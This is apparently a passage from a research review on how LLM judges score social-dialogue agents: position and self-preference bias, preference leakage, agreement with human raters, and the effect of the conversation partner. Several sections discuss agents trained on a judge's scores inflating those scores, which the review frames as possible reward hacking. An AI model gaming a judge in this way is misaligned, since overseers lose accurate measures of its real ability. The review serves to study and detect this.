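Judges that compare texts side by side also have a problem with order. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families choose the better of two answers, then showed them the same pair in reverse order. The judges changed their verdict on 55.4 percent of pairs. Random verdicts would change at most half the time, so the judges must have been responding to position. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that simulated users ranking models strongly preferred whatever came first, while human users did not. SOTOPIA's goal score isn't comparative, so it avoids this problem. But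 when LHRL-VGR's gate rejects the goal reward, Claude rates all eight replies in one list, where order could influence the result.

### Self-preference and real quality

Unlike random noise, a consistent bias does not cancel out, and self-preference is the bias most relevant to a model with several roles. The two main explanations are that a judge might recognize its own writing and favor it, or that it might favor any text it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The difference matters for dialogue training because the first would raise scores only for the judge's own lines, while the second would also raise them for an agent trained to imitate the judge.

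Raw self-preference scores can mislead because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a separate estimate of quality, which it calls a gold judgment, from the score a judge gives its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, that a judge that failed a question is often uncertain what a good answer looks like, so it may choose its own bad answer by guessing.

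To separate guesswork from favoritism, they took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how often the judge voted for its own. They then replaced its answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again. The difference between the two rates is the controlled self-preference. If a judge votes for its own weak answer 50 percent of the time and for the substitute 45 percent of the time, only 5 points count as favoritism. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1 percent of the time, but the controlled effect was 20 points.

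The results for news summaries are more striking, because an earlier study had used the same material to link self-preference to self-recognition. GPT-4's apparent self-preference of 47 to 49 percent became an effect of about −18 to −23 points, meaning that it was more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for an inferior one of its own. This weakens the case that self-recognition is the main cause of self-preference, although another model, GPT-5, judged which summaries were inferior.

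Still, the bias remained on open-ended instructions, where the controlled effect was 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 9.2 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. Conversation resembles these tasks more than it resembles mathematics, so the small overall figure may understate the bias in dialogue judges.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models rate sets of story constraints that they or other models had chosen from a shared pool. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, even when the label was false. It is therefore safer if the judge doesn't know who wrote a transcript.

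Awuni and colleagues measured a related preference, for text from the judge's own model family. No judge rated its own answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measures which family writes the best answers. By that comparison, the Qwen judge favored its family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge showed no bias.

When different judges scored the same answers, each of the four judges gave its own family's answers more support than the other three did, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 percent of the available support, compared with 54.4 percent from the other three. For Yi, the figures were 49.7 and 42.1 percent, also a gap of 7.6 points. Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis barely changed the result.

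Familiarity with the text seems to explain much of this. On average, judges gave each token of text from their own family about twice the probability they gave to text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 percent. This is a statistical association from single prompts rather than long dialogues, but it fits the idea that judges reward text they can easily predict.

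Multi-turn studies also find that some judges favor models from their own family. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) re-scored recorded runs of tool-using agents. Compared with a Gemini judge, a Qwen judge raised the success rates of Qwen agents by 6.8 points and those of other agents by 1.3. A Claude judge showed almost no such difference.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had models judge about 3,700 customer-service conversations between agents and simulated users. Relative to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 gave Claude agents an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. They call this self-preference, but the calculation can't show which judge is biased. The two agents with the highest task success both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, yet the Claude judge ranked them fourth and sixth, and GPT-5.5 ranked them eighth and ninth. The gap may therefore come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude agents rather than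 Claude overrating them.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor an agent because the agent's training data came from the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) calls this a form of contamination. The judge and the model that generated the data can be the same model, one can have inherited from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The paper finds the bias across several models and benchmarks and describes it as harder to detect than previously known biases, since the agent has a different name from the judge and often a different maker.

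Much of the SOTOPIA work fits this description. GPT-4o gave the final scores in SOTOPIA-RL, LHRL-VGR and SDPO, and the agents in all three had imitated either GPT-4o or the related GPT-4-turbo.

We don't know how much this raises SOTOPIA scores. Re-scoring LHRL-VGR's conversations from before and after imitation with unrelated judges would show how much of the 1.53-point gain depends on GPT-4o. Leakage is unlikely to account for the whole gain, because imitation also teaches a small model basic conversational skills.

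### When the judge wrote half the transcript

No study appears to have directly tested how playing the conversation partner affects the scores a model gives as judge, so any claim about this is an inference from the research above.

Even the direction of self-preference bias is uncertain. If the model playing Luis in the blanket scene also judges Ada, it may rate the conversation as unusually natural and score her generously. It may equally rate Luis's arguments as unusually convincing and underrate what Ada achieved. In SOTOPIA, the judge rates each character separately, so a preference for its own lines could raise the partner's score and lower the agent's.

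It probably matters whether the judge's input shows which lines it wrote. A SOTOPIA judge reads a conversation between named characters, with no labels for the models behind them. In a travel-planning experiment in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, GPT-4o plays the user, grades the agent after each turn and ends the conversation when the simulated user's patience runs out. Its role as the user identifies its own lines, so the effect of labels could apply there too.

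*Claw-Eval* (2026) argues that re-scoring existing transcripts can't isolate self-preference, because the simulated user's behaviour is already fixed in them. It instead replaced the simulated user and the judge together and reran the conversations.

| User and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
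| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude came first every time, and its lead was no larger when it both played the user and judged. GPT-5.4 moved from third place to second when it had both roles. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 38 tasks, in which case Claude's 2.6-point leads amount to a single task. Because both roles changed at once, the results can't show whether GPT-5.4 was an easier partner for itself or judged its own dialogues more leniently.

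Crossing the two roles would answer this. Let models $A$ and $B$ each play the partner in a set of conversations with the same agent, then have both models score both sets:

$$D = \big[s_A(T_A)-s_B(T_A)\big]-\big[s_A(T_B)-s_B(T_B)\big]$$

$s_A(T_B)$ is judge $A$'s average score for conversations in which $B$ was the partner. A generally strict judge lowers both brackets equally, and a difficult partner lowers both scores within a bracket, so neither affects $D$. A positive value would mean that judges score the agent higher when they have played its partner. The test needs no training and only two sets of conversations.

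The available evidence makes a large upward bias unlikely when a model scores its own output, but a bias of a few tenths of a point could easily go unnoticed. When GPT-4o was both partner and evaluator in the LHRL-VGR experiments, it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.42 on the full task set and GPT-4o 8.19, although GPT-4o scored higher on the hard tasks. *StoryMI* (2026), which generates therapy dialogues, reports that GPT-5-Nano rated its own dialogues lower than GLM-5 did on five of six qualities, but GPT-5-Nano may simply be stricter in general.

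### Do rankings survive a change of judge?

*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which introduced AMPO, compares the method with ordinary GRPO training on SOTOPIA under three judges. The scores below are for the hard tasks. The paper does not specify whether all three judges read the same conversations.

| Judge | GRPO agent | AMPO agent | Difference |
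|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.85 | 0.41 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.00 | 7.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.44 | 8.58 | 0.14 |

AMPO scores higher than GRPO under every judge, but the choice of judge changes the GRPO agent's score by up to 1.44 points, several times AMPO's lead. Under Llama, that lead shrinks by two thirds. The paper attributes Llama's high scores to its weaker ability to distinguish between conversations, which would also shrink the lead. On the full task set, the lead is about 0.1 under all three judges.

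*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) had DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM judge the same SOTOPIA dialogues. All three ranked the four methods in the same order by goal score on the full set. On the hard tasks, Kimi reversed the top two methods when they were ranked by the average of the seven ratings, with a margin of 0.006.

Studies of other conversations show a similar pattern. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a role-playing benchmark, the Claude, Gemini and GPT judges chose the same top six character models and ranked the first three in the same order. In *AnthroDial* (2026), which tests how human-like a model's casual conversation is, two model judges and human annotators agreed on the bottom two models but ordered the middle ones differently.

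Bodhwani and colleagues used tasks with checkable outcomes to compare each judge's ranking of 25 agents with the agents' actual success rates. The rank correlations were high, from 0.84 to 0.94 for four judges, but fell to between 0.25 and 0.51 among the 11 strongest agents. When two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the worse one 31 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for wider gaps. Some of these apparent errors may be due to uncertainty in the success rates themselves, which was about 4 points.

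By this standard, a different judge would probably still score LHRL-VGR above untrained Qwen, which it beats by about two points. Its 0.18-point lead over AMPO is much less likely to hold. Few of these studies test an agent that trained against one of the judges, so the agreement they found between judges may not extend to agents that have learned a judge's weaknesses.

Claims about rankings also need enough conversations to support them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulated user and judge, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro re-score 46 dialogues. Average ratings for empathy, fit with the user's persona and human-likeness fell by 11 to 13 points out of 100. They concluded that the new judge changed the scores but preserved the rankings. That is hard to accept for empathy, where one Claude model lost 61 points and one Gemini model gained 31, although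 most models had been within about ten points of each other in the full run. With roughly four dialogues per model, neither the old ranking nor a new one is reliable.

Satisfaction with the final goal fell by only 1.8 points in the same test, and Gong and colleagues recommend this measure for comparisons across papers. Judges may agree more easily on goal achievement than on empathy, but most satisfaction scores were already above 80, which left little room for the judges to disagree about success.

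### Panels and shared errors

An obvious response is to use several judges. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used five models from different companies to score 297 conversations and took the median score. The median keeps a single judge's extreme score from distorting the result, and such scores had appeared in about 15 percent of cases in a pilot. None of the five training systems compared earlier uses a panel of judges for its reward, probably because each extra judge adds to the cost of every practice conversation.

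A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If each of $k$ judges has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of four independent judges would cut the variance to a quarter of a single judge's. If the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.7, averaging four would cut it only to 78 percent, and adding more judges could not bring it below 70 percent.

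Bodhwani and colleagues found almost no benefit in practice from averaging judges. The average of four judges chose the wrong agent in 27 of 87 close pairs, the same number as the best single judge. The researchers attribute this to shared errors, but another of their results complicates that explanation, because it shows that the judges' errors overlap only partly. Of the 60 close pairs that at least one of five scoring methods got wrong, all five were wrong on only four, and just one was wrong on 22.

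Declining to choose when the difference between two agents was within the noise did help. It cut the error rate on the close pairs that were still decided to 14.8 percent, but left more than half of all close pairs undecided. LHRL-VGR's variance gate works similarly during training, except that it switches to another reward instead of abstaining.

Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families. For an agent that imitated GPT-4o, three OpenAI judges would provide much less protection than three from different companies, and even those might all favor fluent, agreeable conversation.

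### Judges that disappear

Commercial models change, and their makers eventually withdraw them. Wang and colleagues list the versions they used, GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which is good practice because a model name alone can refer to several versions. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October. Anyone repeating the LHRL-VGR training would therefore probably need a different judge, which would change the reward.

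GPT-4o has lasted longer. Kang and colleagues reported new results for it alongside GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, which suggests that researchers could still use some version of it. That doesn't guarantee access to the August 2024 version, which the published LHRL-VGR scores depend on.

Replacing a judge with its successor doesn't solve the problem, even if the successor is more capable. In the tests by Bodhwani and colleagues, GPT-5.4's ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.94 with actual success, compared with 0.84 for the newer GPT-5.5, which also made more errors on close pairs. The new judge's score for one agent can't simply be added to a table of the old judge's scores for others.

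Researchers can limit the damage by publishing full transcripts, so that others can re-score every agent with one current judge. They can also include a judge with downloadable weights, because nobody can withdraw it from people who have a copy. Awuni and colleagues repeated their judging with the same open models at higher numerical precision and found an average family preference of 6.6 points, compared with 6.7 in the first run.

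## Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings

Two model judges can agree and both be wrong, so researchers eventually have to compare the judges' scores with human ratings. Zhou and colleagues did this in the first SOTOPIA paper, and the agreement was good enough for later researchers to rely on model judges. But no agent in that comparison had trained on the judge's scores, and a judge that rates ordinary conversations accurately may be less accurate on those of an agent trained to raise its scores.

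### Agreement on ordinary conversations

Zhou and colleagues sampled 222 conversations, 180 between two models and 42 with at least one human player. Two people rated each conversation without knowing whether a model or a person had played a character, and the researchers averaged their scores. GPT-4 scored the same conversations using the same instructions. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human averages, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The last column shows how well the human raters agreed with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

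| Dimension | GPT-4 and people, model-played characters | GPT-4 and people, human-played characters | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secret | 0.22 | not reported | 0.95 |

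Goal completion had the highest correlation in both columns, and it was the only dimension on which Zhou and colleagues endorsed GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters regardless of who played the character. Oddly, the human raters didn't agree especially well on it. Their agreement score of 0.38 means that two raters put a character in the same fifth of the scale only about half the time. Random disagreement between raters limits how high any correlation can go, so GPT-4's 0.71 is better than it looks. Raters probably agreed closely on secrets because characters rarely leak them. When nearly every score is zero, raters agree easily and the judge has little variation to track.

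These results are for GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2's goal scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the human scores. GPT-4's goal correlation stayed at 0.71 when the researchers added descriptions of what each range of scores meant to its instructions.

When GPT-4's scores differed from human ratings, they were more often too high. Its average goal score for its own agent was 7.62, compared with 7.30 from people. For GPT-3.5 the averages were 6.45 and 5.19, and for Llama 2 they were 5.38 and 4.27. These averages cover different sets of conversations, so the differences are rough. On hard tasks with a human partner, GPT-4 scored its own agent lower than people did, at 4.85 compared with 5.25. Subtracting the same amount from every GPT-4 score therefore wouldn't reliably correct the error.

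### SOTOPIA-π and the growing gap

The 2024 follow-up, SOTOPIA-π, gave an early and clear warning. It trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the goal score because GPT-4's ratings had matched human ratings most closely on that dimension. GPT-4 wrote the practice tasks and played both characters in the demonstrations, with ten conversations per task. SOTOPIA-π then used GPT-4's goal scores to choose which demonstrations Mistral-7B would imitate, keeping at least the two best for each character in every task.

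In a second step, called self-reinforcement, the small model talked to itself, and the researchers trained it on the 20 percent of its conversations that GPT-4 scored highest. Both steps trained the model only to imitate selected conversations, without a reinforcement learning algorithm such as GRPO, so the pressure to raise the judge's scores was mild by later standards.

GPT-3.5 was the test partner. For each agent, GPT-4 and two human raters scored 28 conversations from the 14 hard scenarios.

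| Agent | GPT-4's goal score | Human goal score | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| After self-reinforcement alone | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| After imitation and self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The fully trained agent trailed GPT-4's own agent by only 0.18 points in GPT-4's scores, but by 0.96 in the human ratings. GPT-4 scored both agents higher than the human raters did, the trained agent by 1.42 points and its own by 0.64.

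The training worked, raising the human goal score by 1.40 points. People also rated the trained agent about two points higher than the untrained one on believability and on relationship. But GPT-4's goal score rose by 2.46 points, so the gain in human ratings was only 57 percent as large. The 1.06-point difference could be reward hacking in the broad sense, though not under the stricter definition from *Correlated Proxies*.

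Imitating GPT-4 widened the gap from 0.36 to 1.27 points, and self-reinforcement then added 0.15. The demonstrations had been filtered using GPT-4's scores, so the agent may have copied examples that already reflected the judge's preferences. Trial-and-error search for the judge's weak spots doesn't explain the first increase, since imitation involves no search.

The human scores for the test partner, GPT-3.5, suggest another possible cause. GPT-3.5 scored 3.64 on its own goal against GPT-4's agent, which scored 5.25. Against the fully trained agent, it scored 5.55 and the agent scored 4.29. The trained agent seems to have reached more agreements, but on terms that suited the other side better. Kong and colleagues similarly remark that imitation made their SDPO agent easier to persuade. SOTOPIA-π interprets the partner's higher scores as a sign that both sides were more likely to get what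 they wanted. That may be right, but a judge that treats a friendly agreement as a success for everyone would overrate an agent that gives up too much. Researchers could test this by comparing the gap between the judge's and human scores in conversations that ended in agreement with the gap in those that didn't.

### How much 28 conversations can show

The sample is small, so the human scores alone support few firm conclusions. The 0.96-point difference between GPT-4's agent and the trained one was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the trained agent's improvement over the untrained model narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The near-tie in GPT-4's scores was also partly due to chance. On a larger set of 140 hard conversations, GPT-4 gave the trained agent 5.34 and its own agent 5.92.

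The gaps are more reliable than the averages, because a lucky draw of easy conversations raises both the judge's score and the human one. A fair test of the judge compares the gap for the trained agent, $T$, with the gap for a reference agent, $R$:

$$\Delta = (\bar s_T - \bar h_T) - (\bar s_R - \bar h_R)$$

Here $\bar s$ is the judge's average score and $\bar h$ is the average human score for the same conversations. If the judge overrates every agent by the same amount, $\Delta$ is zero. In SOTOPIA-π, $\Delta$ is 0.78 when the reference is GPT-4's agent and 1.06 when it is the untrained model.

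The published averages don't show how uncertain those figures are, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 2 points across conversations, which is plausible given the correlations in the table. With 28 conversations per agent, the 95 percent interval around 0.78 would run from about −0.3 to 1.8. The gap widened at each stage of training, which makes chance a less convincing explanation, but one experiment of this size can't establish how large the effect is.

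### Other explanations for the gap

Random errors by human raters would lower the correlation and may explain part of its drop from 0.86 to 0.58, but they would not make people consistently score one agent lower than the judge does. The SOTOPIA-π researchers also discarded and replaced the ratings for about a fifth of the conversations because the two raters strongly disagreed, for example by more than five points on the goal score. This makes the raters look more consistent than they were. The researcher who applied this filter is unlikely to have deliberately favored one agent, since neither the researcher nor the raters knew which character the tested agent was playing. But raters disagreed more often about poor conversations, so the filter may have changed the sample more for weak agents.

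People may simply be stricter than GPT-4. That would widen every gap by a similar amount and leave $\Delta$ at zero.

If GPT-4 simply overrated its own writing, its own agent should have had the largest gap between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings, but that gap was less than half the trained agent's. A subtler form of self-preference is still possible. An agent that imitates GPT-4 may pick up its manner more easily than its results, and a judge has more room to be generous when a character has only half succeeded. The judge could overrate Ada for talking like GPT-4 if she gets the blanket for only an hour, but not if she gets it for the whole night, because she would then deserve the maximum score of 10.

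The judge might also overrate weak agents, whether or not it was used to train them. This may explain why GPT-4 overrated GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 by more than a point in the first SOTOPIA study. In SOTOPIA-π, however, untrained Mistral was one of the two agents GPT-4 scored lowest, and its gap was 0.36. GPT-3.5 talking to a copy of itself had a gap of only 0.13, so weakness alone can't explain a gap of 1.42.

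Averaged over all seven dimensions, the gap between GPT-4's scores and human ratings barely changed, from 0.84 before training to 0.85 after. The gap widened most on the goal dimension, the only one used to select the training data, and narrowed on believability, relationship and social rules. If GPT-4 overrated the trained agent's writing in general, the gap should have widened on every dimension, so these results point to training against the goal score as the explanation. However, the gap on knowledge also grew by 0.82 points, even though knowledge scores weren't used to select the data.

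The evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 overestimated agents trained specifically for this kind of interaction. It doesn't show whether the cause was selecting conversations by GPT-4's scores or imitating GPT-4, because every agent with a gap of more than one point was trained with both. A cleaner experiment would train one agent to imitate another model's conversations, selected by GPT-4, and a second to imitate GPT-4's conversations without selection.

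### Why a high correlation can hide the problem

Most papers that compare a judge's scores with human ratings report a correlation, which ignores any constant difference between the two sets of scores. For example, a judge could score an untrained agent exactly as people do but give a trained agent two extra points every time.

| | Human scores | Judge's scores | Human average | Judge's average |
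|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Trained agent | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4 | 6 |

Within each agent, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings is 1. Yet people rate the agent one point lower after training, while the judge rates it one point higher. Pooling all eight conversations doesn't expose this disagreement either, because the correlation is still 0.90. Scores vary so much between conversations that the judge's two-point bias toward the trained agent barely lowers the correlation.

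In SOTOPIA-π, the correlation fell to 0.58 for the fully trained agent, so the judge had also become worse at telling that agent's good conversations from its bad ones. With only 28 conversations, the 95 percent interval is wide, roughly 0.26 to 0.78. SOTOPIA-π describes the correlations as high across all the agents, although it also warns about the gap.

Wang et al.'s LHRL-VGR paper cites both SOTOPIA and SOTOPIA-π as evidence that GPT-4o's scores correlate highly with human evaluations, but both studies tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, not GPT-4o. In SOTOPIA-π, the correlation was lowest for a small model that had imitated a GPT model and then trained on a judge's scores. The LHRL-VGR agent is also a small model trained in these two steps.

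### Later audits

In a newer and larger check for SocialRL, Wang and colleagues had three people independently judge 100 conversations and compared the average of their ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.930 for goal achievement and 0.946 for the change in the characters' relationship. For the model that scores individual lines during training, the correlation was 0.816 across 497 lines.

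These figures are well above the 0.71 from 2023. The judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, is a newer model, and its task may also be easier. On the SOTOPIA-π tasks, it decides whether the goal was met, yes or no, instead of scoring it from 0 to 10, and it must find a line in which the other character agrees. Polite remarks without a commitment count as failure. People and models will probably agree more often on whether a character agreed to something than on whether a compromise deserves a 5 or a 7.

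Even so, a correlation of 0.93 is compatible with a bias large enough to matter. Suppose the trained agent produced 50 of the 100 conversations, people counted 50 of the 100 as successes, and the judge made only four mistakes, each time passing a failed conversation by the trained agent. The correlation would still be about 0.92, but the judge would have overstated the trained agent's success rate by 8 percentage points, which is most of the 10-point improvement that SocialRL reports for Qwen2.5-7B on the SOTOPIA-π tasks. Nothing suggests that the judge's real mistakes followed this pattern, but the correlation can't rule it out.

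To detect an effect like the one in SOTOPIA-π, the SocialRL audit would have needed conversations from both the trained and the untrained agent, with the same partner and scenarios. It would then have needed to compare the judge's average score with the human average separately for each agent. The description of the audit gives neither average scores nor separate results for each agent. The raw ratings may be enough to calculate both if the researchers recorded which agent took part in each conversation.

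The human evaluation of LHRL-VGR had a different purpose, which was to compare three versions of the agent. At 50 points in conversations from SOTOPIA's hard tasks, Wang and colleagues had each version write a strategy and a reply. One version was trained on both steps together, and the other two were trained on one step after the other. Three linguistics graduate students jointly picked the best strategy and the best reply, and they favored the jointly trained version. With three candidates and 50 choices, a version needs to win about 24 times before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

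This supports training the two steps together. It doesn't test the judge's goal scores, because the students compared single replies without seeing how the conversations would have ended. All three versions had also trained on Claude's scores, so if that training inflates a score, it may have inflated the scores of all three. Because the students decided jointly, there is no way to measure how much they would have agreed independently.

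A suitable audit would give human raters complete conversations from the trained agent and from GPT-4o, each with the same partner, and ask them for goal scores from 0 to 10. The result could change the paper's main finding, because a $\Delta$ of 0.78, as in SOTOPIA-π, would erase the trained agent's lead over GPT-4o on both task sets. $\Delta$ might be smaller here, since the training judge was not the final evaluator. But the agent had first imitated GPT-4o, and a similar imitation step produced most of the gap in SOTOPIA-π.

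Such an audit is affordable. If the difference between judge and human scores again has a standard deviation of 2 points, about 100 conversations per agent would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a $\Delta$ of 0.78. With two raters per conversation and the pay and rating times from the first SOTOPIA study, comparing two agents would take 67 to 100 hours and cost roughly $830 to $1,240.

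## Changing the conversation partner: effects on scores and on what is learned

Human raters can catch a judge that misreads a conversation, but they can't tell from a transcript whether a different partner would have made the goal harder to reach. To measure the partner's effect, researchers have to change the partner and keep the same judge. Doing this after training shows how much an agent's score depends on the partner, while doing it during training shows how much the agent's skills depend on the partner it learned with.

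### The same agents with four partners

In *SocialRL*, Wang and colleagues tested each agent with four partners on 259 scenarios held out from training. One judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, decided whether the agent had achieved its goal in each conversation. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, for GPT-5.5 and for four small models before and after training.

| Agent | With Qwen2.5-7B | With Qwen3-8B | With Qwen3.5-35B | With GPT-5.5 |
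|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.5 | 38.4 | 44.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 43.3 | 45.8 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.2 | 44.2 | 55.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.7 | 48.1 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 44.3 | 47.1 | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 50.2 | 54.3 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 22.0 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, trained | 42.4 | 48.0 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
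| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 64.9 | 75.3 | 78.9 |

GPT-5.5 achieved its goal in 57.0 percent of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and in 78.9 percent with a copy of itself. The small models also did better with each successive partner. On average, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5.5 as the partner raised their success rate by 18.0 points, while training raised it by 10.7. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B did better with GPT-5.5 as its partner than any of the trained models did with Qwen2.5-7B.

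GPT-5.5 ranked first and the trained Llama second with every partner, but the order below them changed. The trained Qwen2.5-7B ranked second among the four trained models when GPT-5.5 was the partner, but last with Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-35B. The main training method helped with every partner. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with ArCHer, an earlier reinforcement learning method, which lowered the success rate with two of the partners and raised it with the other two. Testing with a single partner could therefore have led to either conclusion about ArCHer.

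On SOTOPIA-hard, where the judge gave goal scores from 0 to 10, every agent in the table except the untrained Gemma scored lower with GPT-5.5 as the partner than with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.5's own score fell from 8.49 to 6.95. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.49 and Gemma's by 1.81 when the partner was Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered them by 0.64 and 0.83 when it was GPT-5.5.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the conversation partner, the untrained Gemma scored 5.14, the lowest of the four untrained models, but with GPT-5.5 as the partner it scored 7.05, slightly above GPT-5.5's own score. The hard set has only 14 scenarios, and scores often varied by a few tenths of a point between runs, so the exact order is unreliable. Even so, a ranking with one partner clearly can't replace a ranking with another.

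### Why a goal score belongs to a pair of speakers

Most social goals need something from the other speaker, such as a concession, a promise or a piece of information. A capable partner follows a complicated proposal, remembers what it has already accepted and states its agreement clearly. Clear agreement matters a great deal on the 259 scenarios, because the judge counts a success only if it finds an explicit commitment from the partner. On the hard tasks, where the characters' interests conflict more, the same abilities probably help the partner protect its own goal. But the judge also follows different scoring instructions for the two sets of tasks, which may explain part of the reversal.

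In one of the paper's examples, Ethan wants to get Benjamin, played by GPT-5.5, to take faster turns in a board game without offending him. When the untrained Qwen2.5-7B plays Ethan, Benjamin decides on a one-minute limit himself and Ethan only agrees, so the judge scores Ethan's goal as a failure. When the trained model plays Ethan, Benjamin opens by inviting the others to call a timer if he stalls. Ethan suggests a timer, they settle on ninety seconds, and the judge records a success.

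Wang and colleagues present this as evidence of a better strategy. The trained Ethan did take more initiative, but Benjamin had also given him a better opening. A less cooperative Benjamin might have defended his slow play in both conversations.

The score of agent $i$ with partner $j$ can be split into four parts:

$$s_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the agent's general strength, $b_j$ is how easy the partner makes things for every agent, and $c_{ij}$ is how well this agent does with this partner in particular. Comparing two agents with the same partner removes $b_j$ but not $c_{ij}$. On the hard tasks, the effect of training on Qwen3-8B differed by 1.13 points depending on whether the partner was Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-5.5. Apart from noise, that difference comes entirely from $c_{ij}$.

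LHRL-VGR's lead over GPT-4o could also be larger or smaller with another test partner, since GPT-4o was the only one.

### Training one assistant with different simulated users

SocialRL compares partners at test time but does not compare agents trained with different partners. The best evidence on the effect of training partners comes from ordinary chat between a user and an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm, and changed only the simulated user.

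They built four main simulators from Qwen2.5-14B. Three were role-playing simulators, meaning that the general assistant model received instructions to act as a human user:

- The simple version invented the whole user side of the conversation from a short summary of what the user wanted. Its instructions told it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
- Another version started with a real user's opening message and invented the rest.
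- The persona version also started with a real message, but could play an impatient user, a careless typist or someone who kept asking side questions.

For the fourth, a human-trained simulator, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the user side of about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with OpenAI models. This simulator also started from a real opening message.

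The assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained with GRPO on about 100,000 conversations per run, each up to five exchanges long. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and the reward was the average of the two scores. The judges were given the simulated user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it.

In the persona version, Suh and colleagues gave every attempt in a GRPO group the same persona. Otherwise, an attempt that happened to get a patient user would look better than one with an impatient user.

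After training, they tested each assistant with all the simulators, including another human-trained one that no assistant had trained with. It was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The table shows average judge scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with a row for each test simulator and a column for each kind of training.

| User at test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simple role-play | Trained with role-play and real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with human-trained simulator |
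|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Human-trained | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New human-trained | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

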